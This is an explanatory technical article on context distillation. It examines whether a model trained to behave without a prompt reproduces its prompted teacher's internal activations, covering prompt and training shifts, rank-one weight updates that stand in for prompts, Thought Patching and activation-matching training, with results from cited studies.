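# Measuring whether a prompt-free distilled model reproduces its prompted teacher's activations

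## The prompted teacher, the prompt-free student and what is compared

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. For example, a chatbot might run with a system prompt (a standing instruction, usually invisible to the user) to give short answers in French. The prompt takes up part of the model's limited input and adds computation to every request. An engineer can avoid both by training the model to imitate its own prompted behaviour and then deleting the prompt. The original model is the base model. The teacher is the base model with the prompt in its input, and the student is the trained model, which normally runs without the prompt.

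A good student gives the same answers as its teacher, but it is much less clear that it produces them in the same way. A prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, whereas training changes the weights. The two interventions might produce the same internal states, or they might have only the final output in common. To find out, researchers have to compare activations across runs that differ in input, weights or both, and there are several ways to set up that comparison incorrectly.

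### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In most current models, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. At any depth, the result is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses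 these probabilities to generate its answer one token at a time.

Feed-forward blocks treat each token separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. From every token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights. For token $i$ the output is

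$$z_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\, W_O ,$$

where $K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. A prompt affects the rest of the text through this operation alone. When the teacher computes the first word of its answer, its heads can draw on the keys and values of the tokens "in French". The influence runs forward only: as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, a hidden state depends on its own token and the ones before it, so anything that precedes the prompt is identical with and without it.

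Training changes the matrices the model computes with. Engineers often do this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze an original matrix $W$ and learn a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. A square matrix of width 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,000. An adapter changes how the model computes queries, keys or values for every token, without adding any tokens.

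### The loss

The technique goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, that made a language model act as a polite and helpful assistant, and they wanted the same behaviour without the long prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt's text would not have produced it, because fine-tuning teaches the model that texts in general look like the prompt, whereas prompting conditions the model on it. The paper gives the example of a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt, which puts high probability on 64 as the next token. A model fine-tuned on that list does not start a fresh text with 64, though it picks up the counting pattern once one begins.

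Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to match the prompted distribution directly, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the base model, $C$ the fixed prompt, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $X$ text from a large corpus. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $Q$ gives low probability to things that $P$ makes likely. Suppose a user asks why trees lose their leaves, and the teacher puts probability 0.9 on "Pour" as its first word while the untrained student puts 0.01 there. Lumping all other tokens together, the divergence at that token is about 3.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and it falls to zero as the student's probability rises to 0.9.

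A year later, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) turned this into a general method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The teacher and student start from the same parameters and differ only in the templates that wrap each input. The teacher's template contains instructions, examples and explanations, while the student's contains little or nothing beyond the task itself. *Prompt Baking* (2024) has the same aim but uses different notation, seeking weights $\theta_u$ whose unprompted distribution approximates the original model's distribution under prompt $u$.

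The methods of 2026 mostly fit one formula, which Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, write in roughly this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the prompt, $y$ a response, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$, and $D$ some measure of divergence. The two main forms differ in $\pi$, the model that generates $y$. In off-policy distillation the teacher generates it. In on-policy distillation the student generates it, and the teacher only supplies probabilities at each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pairs the on-policy form with the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta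 \| p_0)$, which concentrates the student on the teacher's most probable tokens instead of spreading it over everything the teacher might produce.

An off-policy student trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own text, including any mistakes. An on-policy student trains on its own text, so it gets no practice at behaviour it never produces. On mathematics problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts, Hao and colleagues found that off-policy training helped substantially and on-policy training hardly at all. Their explanation is that later parts of a new behaviour become learnable only once the earlier parts appear in the student's own text. In the French example, the loss can push the student towards "Pour" from the first training step, but the student can learn little from it about the rest of the sentence until it starts sentences in French.

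The choice of training tokens also affects comparisons of hidden states. Askell and colleagues trained on corpus text, while the formula above puts a target on response tokens only. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) lists this choice among the three main ways in which versions of the method differ. When only response tokens have targets, training shapes the student's states on the question tokens only through their effect on the later response tokens.

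Judged by their outputs, distilled students match their prompted teachers to varying degrees. Snell and colleagues distilled task instructions into an 11-billion-parameter model, which raised its score on Rouge-L, a measure of text overlap, from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. Askell and colleagues found that human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Ye and colleagues report students that outperform their teachers. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% without a system prompt and 72.2% with one, while the on-policy student scored 76.7%. The higher accuracy is useful, but it means the student answered at least 4.5% of the questions differently from its teacher.

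### Four runs and two shifts

Two sets of weights, each with and without the prompt, make four possible runs.

| Run | Weights | Prompt in the input | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base without prompt | original | no | a paragraph in English |
| Base with prompt (the teacher) | original | yes | one short sentence in French |
| Student without prompt | distilled | no | one short sentence in French |
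| Student with prompt | distilled | yes | the usual loss does not constrain it |

The last run can produce worse answers, even though it looks redundant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the prompt back in front of on-policy students and saw both lower accuracy and frequent reversals of correct answers in 8 of 14 configurations.

Write $h_{\ell,t}(\theta, c)$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ on token $t$ in a model with weights $\theta$ and prompt $c$, with $\varnothing$ for no prompt. Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights and $\theta_S$ the student's. The prompt shift is what the prompt does to a hidden state when the weights stay fixed:

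$$\Delta^{\text{prompt}}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t}(\theta_0, c) - h_{\ell,t}(\theta_0, \varnothing).$$

The training shift is what distillation does to the same state when no prompt is present:

$$\Delta^{\text{train}}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t}(\theta_S, \varnothing) - h_{\ell,t}(\theta_0, \varnothing).$$

The training shift $\Delta^{\text{train}}$ and the prompt shift $\Delta^{\text{prompt}}$ start from the same unprompted base state, so the student's state minus the teacher's is $\Delta^{\text{train}} - \Delta^{\text{prompt}}$. The student reproduces the teacher's state if and only if the two shifts are equal. Averaging the prompt shift over many inputs gives a prompt-difference vector, which researchers can add to a model's activations to steer it.

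Comparing shifts is more informative than comparing the teacher's and student's states directly, because most of a hidden state has nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose the base state is $(10, 0, 0)$, the teacher state is $(10, 1, 0)$ and the student state is $(10, 0, 1)$. The cosine between teacher and student is 0.99, even though training has moved the state in a direction unrelated to the prompt's. The shifts from the base state are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and their cosine is zero.

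The subtraction is meaningful only if both models use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and all the matrices that connect to it, without changing a model's behaviour. Two independently trained models can therefore hold the same information in vectors that look unrelated. Context distillation mostly avoids this problem because the student begins as a copy of the base model. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is a separate, stronger model. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) stresses that here the teacher's only advantage is the information in its context. But Ye and colleagues also distil from larger teachers into smaller students, where direct subtraction is impossible, and they describe a variant in which teacher and student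 share weights that change together. In that variant, the target starts as the base model with the prompt and ends as the trained student with the prompt.

The size of the prompt shift varies with the layer and the pair of prompts. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how far changing the prompt moves the activations of ordinary prompted models, dividing the squared distance by the squared size of the original activations. This ratio grew with depth in all six groups of prompt pairs. It was largest when the starting prompt was irrelevant, and smallest when both prompts asked about the same attribute at the same level of detail. A raw distance between teacher and student is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the prompt moved the base model at that layer.

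### Lining up the runs

If each model generates its own response, the base model writes English and the teacher writes French, and a hidden state on "leaves" has no counterpart on "feuilles". Teacher forcing solves this by feeding every run the same response text and recording the hidden states as each model processes it. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) uses it for a similar comparison, between a model with worked examples in its prompt and a model fine-tuned on such examples. To prepare targets for a loss on hidden states, the researchers let the prompted model generate a response, attached it to the bare question, and compared activations at the response tokens, using the outputs of the attention blocks rather than the full residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompt. Nadaf generated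 a response once under a neutral system prompt, then ran it behind a prompt describing a reckless speaker and again behind one describing a cautious speaker. He checked that the token identifiers were the same in both passes, since a tokenizer can split identical text differently depending on the surrounding text.

Once the base model has processed "Pour économiser" in the shared response, it gives French words a high probability even without the prompt. The unprompted run now has some of the prompt's content through the response text, so the prompt shift on later tokens no longer captures everything the prompt contributed. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) avoids this by measuring at the last token before the response begins, where the state reflects the whole input and none of the answer. This gives only one position per question, which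 is informative about the language the answer will start in but probably less so about how the model keeps the answer short.

Researchers can compare activations only at tokens that occur in both runs, so they have to exclude the prompt's tokens. Chat templates, which put fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, can also cause mismatches. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* leaves out a date line that Llama's template inserts, so that positions match across models. It also has to allow for Gemma's template, which has no separate slot for a system prompt and puts it inside the user's turn. When the teacher reasons on a scratch-pad before answering, as in some of Snell and colleagues' experiments, only the final answer is common to both runs, and the teacher's activations there also depend on reasoning that the student never had.

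A twelve-token prompt also shifts every later token by twelve positions. This does little harm by itself in most current models, because they use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows algebraically that position then affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them, and shifting the whole question and answer together doesn't change those distances. The prompt's tokens do take a share of the attention weights, but that is part of the effect under study.

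The first token in the input needs separate treatment. It can attend only to itself, and in many models it acquires enormous values in a few coordinates. Sun and colleagues placed nearly every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position and found that over 98% developed these extreme values there, but rarely elsewhere. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in Llama models to the first two layers, which push whatever token comes first towards one fixed direction. If the input has no start marker, the first word of the question is in this position in the prompt-free runs but comes later in the teacher's run, so its prompt shift is huge for reasons unrelated to French. Putting the same start marker at the beginning of every run and excluding it from all averages avoids this. The marker matters more in some models than in others.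 When Peng and colleagues removed it from Mistral-7B's input, the share of attention heads that concentrated on the first position fell from 87% to 2%, while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed beyond its first two layers.

### Same outputs, same states, same computation

Even with the runs lined up, "the student reproduces the teacher" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that both runs assign about the same probabilities to the next token, given the same question and partial answer. The standard loss rewards only this agreement in outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which deals with small students of larger teachers, calls this reliance on outputs a bottleneck, because the student gets no information about how the teacher produced them. Mishra and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained to reproduce prompted outputs need not function like the prompted model.

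A stronger claim is that the hidden states agree at every layer and token. This claim is informative mainly for the layers between the input and the final layer. Agreement in the final layer nearly follows from agreement in the outputs. Qwen2.5's output matrix has about 152,000 rows, one per vocabulary item, and only a few thousand columns, so if training leaves the matrix unchanged, generally only one normalised final vector yields a given set of probabilities. At the input, every run starts from the same token vectors unless training changed them.

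The strongest claim is shared computation, meaning that both runs use the same internal variables and the same components to reach the output. Equal hidden states do not establish this, because the residual stream is a sum and different block contributions can add up to the same total. The runs can also share a computation when their hidden states differ, since both might use the one variable that matters, say "the answer is in French", and differ only along directions that no later layer uses.

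Taken literally, the teacher's whole route is closed to the student. For any one head and any token after the prompt, the average of values in the teacher's run splits into two parts,

$$o_t = \lambda_t\, o_t^{\text{prompt}} + (1 - \lambda_t)\, o_t^{\text{rest}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the total attention weight on the prompt's tokens and each $o$ on the right is an average over its own group of tokens. The student has no prompt tokens, hence no first term. Whatever the teacher's heads fetch from "in French", the student must generate from its altered weights and the question itself. A shared computation can therefore begin only after that step. The student's weights might write the same "French" variable into the residual stream at layer 5, and the later layers might then use it just as they do in the teacher. They might instead leave the middle layers almost untouched and raise the probability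 of French words near the end. Both students would write the same sentence, and the loss would not distinguish them. What the measurements have to find is the layer, if there is one, at which the two runs meet.

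## The case that weights can reproduce what a prompt does

A student may be able to match its teacher without prompt tokens to attend to. If its weights supply the vectors that attention to the prompt would have added to each hidden state, every later step of the calculation is the same as in the teacher. For any single token, such weights exist in nearly all current models, and one can calculate them exactly without training.

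### An exact change for one token

Take a layer that multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$, and suppose the prompt changes the input to $z+d$. The unprompted model still has only $z$, so it needs a different matrix, $W+M$, that satisfies

$$(W+M)z = W(z+d), \quad\text{or simply}\quad Mz = Wd .$$

Many matrices do this. The one with the smallest entries (in sum of squares) is $M = (Wd)z^\top/\|z\|^2$, which works because $z^\top z = \|z\|^2$ cancels the denominator. Hence

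$$W(z+d) = \left(W + \frac{(Wd)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}\right) z .$$

The correction has rank one, meaning that its output is always some multiple of a single vector, here $Wd$.

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $z = (1,0)$ and $d = (0,1)$. With the prompt, the layer outputs $(1,1)$. The formula gives

$$W + M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

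which maps $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, as it should. Now take a second token, $z = (0,1)$, to which the prompt adds the same $d$. The correct output is $(0,2)$, but the new matrix leaves $(0,1)$ where it was. The correction responds only to the part of an input that lies along $(1,0)$, and this token has none.

A constant bias would work for both tokens. Adding $Wd = (0,1)$ to every output gives $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, and the same bias works for any other token with the same $d$. A correction matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ also works for both tokens, but it adds $(0,2)$ to a third token, $z = (1,1)$, which is twice the correct amount. In general, one matrix can fit as many tokens as the input has dimensions, provided their vectors are linearly independent. With more tokens than that, an exact fit requires $Wd$ to be a linear function of $z$.

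In a real model $d$ does vary from token to token. Recall that a head's output in the teacher is a mixture of an average over the prompt's tokens and an average over the rest, with weight $\lambda_t$ on the prompt. If both runs enter the layer with the same states, deleting the prompt leaves only the average over the rest, so the prompt's contribution is

$$d_t = \lambda_t\,(o_t^{\text{prompt}} - o_t^{\text{rest}}).$$

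All three quantities on the right depend on the token's own query. In the French example, the token just before the answer might attend heavily to the prompt, while a comma in the middle of the question barely attends to it.

### From one layer to a whole model

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the identity for transformer blocks, where $z$ is the token's vector after attention without the prompt, $d$ is the difference the prompt makes to it, and $W$ is the first matrix of the feed-forward block. Because $d$ enters the residual stream, it travels around the feed-forward block as well as through it. The rank-one change to $W$ accounts for the path through the block, and adding $d$ to the block's output bias accounts for the path around it. With both changes, the block's output equals the teacher's. The next block then starts from the same state, and the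 argument repeats up to the last layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, with a separate update for each.

This result covers hidden states as well as outputs. If training produced these weights, the training shift would equal the prompt shift after every feed-forward block. The two runs would still differ inside each block, because the student's attention output lacks $d$ until the feed-forward block supplies it. A comparison of attention outputs, such as Mishra and colleagues', would therefore show a difference even in this ideal case. Dherin and colleagues checked the algebra on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression problems, and the two runs' intermediate states agreed to about one part in a million.

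Most current language models have no output bias in the feed-forward block, so other parameters have to add $d$ to the block's output. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that this is possible in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In Llama-style models, a rank-one change to the block's output matrix is enough. Gemma models normalise the block's output and then multiply it by a learned scale, so the scale can be changed instead. In general, a model needs some parameters that can compensate for any change to the block's input and others that can shift its output by any chosen vector. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon all meet this requirement. A model that normalised the output without a learned scale would not, because the size of its output would have a fixed limit, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no such model in use.

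They tested the theory on Gemma 3 1B, with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At every step they computed new weights that absorbed both the prompt and the text so far, then ran the model on the latest token alone. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model's top token always matched the prompted model's. In 16-bit arithmetic, the top tokens matched only 87.5% of the time because the Gemma update divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable form of the update brought agreement back to 100%.

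Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many weight changes give the same output. They spread theirs over all layers, but in theory the last layer could make the whole correction. In practice this caused numerical problems, though changing a few late layers was enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy. A student changed only in those layers would give the teacher's answers, but its hidden states would be identical to the unprompted base model's through most of the network. The theory therefore guarantees that, for a given token, students exist both with and without the teacher's hidden states.

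### One change for many tokens

A student has to process every token with the same weights, so it can't use weights that change with each token. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for the single weight change that comes closest to all the per-token changes. Their algorithm, Thought Patching, uses a few example inputs with their answers and no gradient descent. It processes each batch of examples as follows.

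1. Run the original model on the prompt, the input and the answer. At every layer, record the attention output $A_i$ on each token $i$ of the input and answer.
2. Starting at the lowest layer, run the model on the same text without the prompt, using whatever patches it already has, and record the attention output $a_i$.
3. Subtract to get the discrepancy $\delta_i = A_i - a_i$, which is what the prompt would still add to that token.
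4. Average the discrepancies over all tokens and add the mean to the layer's output bias. This is the "thought vector".
5. Find the matrix $M$ that minimises $\sum_i \|M a_i - W\delta_i\|^2$ and add it to $W$. This is the "thought matrix".
6. Go to the next layer and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is the calculation behind a prompt-difference vector, applied to attention outputs. If the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space, the solution to step 5 is

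$$M = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

a sum of rank-one terms with a correction for overlap between tokens. For the first two tokens of the worked example, this gives the matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which is exact. With the third token included, the second row becomes $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. The first two tokens then receive two thirds of $d$ and the third receives four thirds, so the matrix is now slightly wrong for all of them. (Gemma has no output bias, so for this model Mazzawi and colleagues fold the mean into the block's output matrix.)

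They report these results for Gemma 3 1B:

| Task | With the prompt | Patched, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Rewriting toxic comments (remaining toxicity) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| French words to English (similarity score) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words to English (similarity score) | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |
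| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries (accuracy) | 100% | 91% |

The patches needed only five or ten examples for most of these tasks. The result on capitals was weak even though the model already knew many of them and the patch mainly had to convey the instruction. In the dictionary task, accuracy with 32 entries fell from 91% to 42.7% when the test questions were phrased differently from the examples. The patch had fitted the particular token vectors in the examples better than it had captured the dictionary.

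Thought Patching has done less well elsewhere. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) tested it on twelve classification benchmarks, with worked examples as the prompt. On Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 70.8%, below the 73.5% the same model scored with no examples. It also fell below the unprompted score on Qwen3.5-0.8B, but on Gemma-2-27B it beat the unprompted score by 2.5 points. The paper promotes a competing method, so its numbers for Thought Patching warrant some caution.

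Their own method supports the view better. It changes the attention block's output matrix, where $d$ arises, and fits the change by least squares to the difference between prompted and unprompted runs. On Llama-3.2-3B, the patched model averaged 80.7% without examples, compared with 78.6% for the original model with them. The patch also worked when the model wrote longer answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the patched model matched the prompted model at 70.3%, while the unprompted model scored 51.4%.

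Woo and colleagues then tested the patch's bias and matrix separately, which gives an indirect test of whether $d$ is the same for every token. The constant bias alone scored 72.8%, no better than using no patch, while the matrix alone scored 80.6%. So the prompt's contribution varies between tokens in ways that affect the answer. But a fixed linear function of the unprompted attention output captures enough of the variation to recover the prompt's benefit. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) likewise finds that one shared vector is not enough, in a model that also processes images. Two vectors do better, one for the tokens next to the answer and another for the rest.

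A fixed weight change can also have an effect that depends on the input. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models direct access to the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and sixteen examples of a task such as finding antonyms. The frontier models had to make the small model perform the task without examples, and they could not use gradient descent. In most runs, they measured the shift that the examples caused in the residual stream and wrote it into the weights. The sparsest edits used a few feed-forward units that were otherwise almost inactive. Each unit's input weights detect the format of the question, and its output weights add the shift.

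With the edits that Claude Fable 5.1 completed, the small model averaged 88.5% accuracy, against 89.3% with the examples in its prompt. The edits typically changed 8,512 of the model's 494 million parameters. At the last token before the answer, the resulting shift in activations had an average cosine of 0.70 with the shift from the examples, compared with 0.04 for random edits of the same size. But when Skianis and Likas rephrased the task as a question and answer, the edited model's accuracy dropped to 13%, while the prompted model kept 89%.

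### Where training stores the contents of a prompt

Ordinary training produced none of these weight changes. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) studies where gradient descent puts information that a model previously took from its context. In context-enhanced learning, a model trains on correct answers with helpful text in its input, and the researchers gradually remove that text. In context distillation, the student instead trains to match the teacher's probabilities, usually without the prompt.

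The task was a chain of five translations between invented alphabets. Each step had its own rule book, which mapped pairs of letters to other pairs, and the string shifted by one place before each step to change the pairs. Zhu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on many random sets of rule books, until it could apply any set in its context. They then fixed one set and continued training while dropping more and more of its rules from the input. The final model could translate without any rule books, after about a tenth of the examples needed to train without them.

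To find where the model used each book in context, the researchers altered ten of that book's rules and looked for the first layer where the hidden states on later tokens changed. The model used the books in order, with the first translation step in earlier layers and the last in later ones. Altering rules that the current string did not need had almost no effect.

To find where the trained model stored each rule book, they built hybrids that took a run of consecutive layers from the trained model and all other layers from the model as it was before the rules were trained into its weights. They then left one rule book out of the context. If the hybrid still translated correctly, the transplanted layers had to contain that book. Each book occupied a small group of layers, with no overlap between books.

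The layers that store a book come just before the layers where the earlier model began to use the same book from its context. Layer 17 is one such boundary. This makes sense if the later layers work much as before, because they would then need the stored rules by the depth at which rules from the context used to arrive.

This is the pattern we would expect if the prompted and trained computations become the same partway through the network, and gradient descent produced it without a loss term on hidden states. But the training schedule probably helped a lot. The rules disappeared from the context gradually over the first 60% of training, so at the start the model could reduce its loss by filling small gaps in a computation that already worked. A student in context distillation loses the whole prompt at once, and nothing keeps the rest of the teacher's computation in place while the student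 learns. Zhu and colleagues also compared where information was located, not the hidden states themselves, so they did not establish that the two computations become the same after the boundary.

### Prompting as gradient descent

Some older work made a bolder claim, that a model with examples in its prompt is already training itself in effect. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that attention to examples has the same algebraic form as a step of gradient descent, and reported that GPT models behaved similarly under prompting and fine-tuning. The likeness is easiest to see in linear attention, which omits the softmax. There, the prompt's contribution to a token with query $q$ is

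$$\sum_{y} v_y\,(k_y^\top q) = \Big(\sum_{y} v_y k_y^\top\Big)\, q ,$$

where $y$ runs over the prompt's tokens. The bracket is a sum of rank-one matrices, and so is the change that gradient descent makes to a linear layer. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that linear transformers trained on regression problems did learn to perform updates like those of gradient descent.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) questioned whether any of this applies to real language models. The supporting experiments often used models trained specifically to learn from examples in context, and the theoretical constructions used hand-picked weights unlike those of pretrained models. Shen and colleagues found that, in pretrained models, the order of the examples affected prompting and gradient descent differently. Dherin and colleagues can also write their updates as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that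 any sequence of additive changes can take that form. The exact replacement of a prompt by weights holds whether or not prompting resembles training.

### From existence to training

In linear attention, the matrix in brackets does not depend on the question, so a single fixed matrix contains everything the prompt contributes. A student would need an equivalent of this matrix to replace the prompt exactly. With softmax, the prompt's contribution no longer reduces to one fixed matrix, because the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the query. Dherin and colleagues take this to suggest that, in general, no single weight update can represent a prompt exactly for all inputs. A student has one set of weights, so it can probably only approximate the prompt. Distillation allows more freedom than Thought Patching, since it can change queries, keys and every other matrix in the model together.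 The approximation could be very close on the kinds of input that the student trains on.

Ordinary training may not find weights that reproduce the teacher's states. Skianis and Likas also tested a fixed rank-one change based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues, tuning only its layer and scale, and it averaged 13% accuracy over their six tasks. A rank-one change trained by gradient descent averaged 88%, as did full context distillation, so training was much better at finding a change that works for a whole task. But the losses used to train both depended only on the answers, so neither directly rewarded a match with the teacher's hidden states.

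## The case that training on outputs leaves the inside different

Some researchers think that a model trained only on answers usually ends up with hidden states unlike those of the prompted model. Mishra and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A model that learns a task from examples in its prompt has to rely on circuits that work for many tasks, so it tends to pick up patterns that generalise. A model trained on a few answers can learn a shortcut instead. For example, if the training set has four film reviews and the two positive ones happen to be longer, the model can fit all four labels by responding to length, which doesn't reliably predict whether other reviews are positive.

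Mishra and colleagues treat activations as a "footprint" of the processing behind an answer. They reason that if fine-tuning and prompting lead to similar answers but different activations, the two methods adapt the model in different ways. Their experiment also tested the idea that prompting is a hidden form of gradient descent. If it were, training a model on a set of examples should produce roughly the same activations as putting those examples in its prompt.

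### Fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt

For each set of 2 to 16 worked examples, the researchers put the examples in the original model's prompt and also fine-tuned a copy of the model on them until the loss stopped improving. They then gave both models 100 test questions per dataset, leaving the examples out of the fine-tuned copy's prompt, and recorded the output of each attention block at the answer tokens. They tested Qwen3-4B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on tasks that included classifying film reviews and news articles, answering science questions and solving school mathematics problems.

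For each layer $\ell$ and answer token $t$ they computed the cosine between the two attention outputs,

$$\mathrm{asim}_{\ell,t} = \frac{a^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}\cdot a^{\text{prompted}}_{\ell,t}}{\|a^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}\|\,\|a^{\text{prompted}}_{\ell,t}\|},$$

and averaged it over tokens, questions and datasets to get one score per layer. Similarity was low overall. It was higher near the first and last layers, with a clear gap in the middle. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the outer layers process tokens individually, while the middle layers process the set of examples as a whole. But some agreement at the two ends is to be expected anyway, because both runs read the same tokens and choose from the same few answers.

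They then asked whether closing the gap would improve the fine-tuned model. Their method, IA2, trains the prompt-free model on the prompted model's attention outputs with a squared-error loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IA2}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| A_i - A_i^{\text{prompted}} \big\|^2 ,$$

where $A_i$ contains the attention outputs for training question $i$ at every layer and response token. The correct answer to question $i$ is not a target. The prompted model sees the other $N-1$ examples with their answers, and the prompt-free model learns to copy the resulting activations. (Other methods use different hidden states as targets.) In a two-stage version, ordinary training on correct answers follows.

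The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with four examples. The number after each accuracy is the expected calibration error (lower is better), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Trained on correct answers | Activation matching only | Activation matching, then correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 85.4%, 0.13 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 82.7%, 0.28 | 90.4%, 0.06 |
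| Science questions (SciQ) | 87.7%, 0.07 | 88.3%, 0.07 | 90.4%, 0.09 | 91.7%, 0.05 |
| True-or-false reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.0%, 0.07 | 52.4%, 0.29 | 62.2%, 0.16 | 62.4%, 0.29 |

Activation matching clearly improved accuracy, but its effect on calibration was mixed. Across all the training runs, models more similar to the prompted model tended to have lower calibration error. On film reviews, however, activation matching alone produced worse calibration than ordinary fine-tuning. The most similar models were not the most accurate, which makes sense because the prompted model is sometimes wrong.

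Another test suggests that the students trained with activation matching had copied something real about the prompted model. Mishra and colleagues trained on science questions with four options and tested on questions with eight. The prompted model did worse on the eight-option questions as more examples were added to its prompt. Students trained with activation matching alone showed the same decline, but those then trained on correct answers did not.

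However, the gains might come from having more information about the task rather than from avoiding shortcuts. With four film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning has four one-word targets. For each of those words, activation matching in Llama-3.2-1B has about 33,000 numbers as targets (16 layers of 2,048). Almost any method that supplied that much more information might improve on four labels.

The two-stage models are more informative about hidden states because, even after training on correct answers, their activations stayed closer to the prompted model's than did those of models trained only on correct answers. The second stage used the same loss and examples as ordinary fine-tuning, and only the starting weights differed. So there were weights with low loss and activations fairly close to the prompted model's, but gradient descent from the original model did not reach them.

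### Overlap between weight changes

Activations mostly reflect the base model's frozen weights, so Mishra and colleagues also compared the low-rank adapters directly. An adapter of rank $r$ can change a layer's output only within an $r$-dimensional subspace. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are orthonormal bases for two such subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\big\|U_1^\top U_2\big\|_F^2 ,$$

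the sum of all squared entries of $U_1^\top U_2$, divided by $r$. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. In three dimensions, the plane of the first two axes and the plane of the first and third axes share one direction out of two, and they score 0.5.

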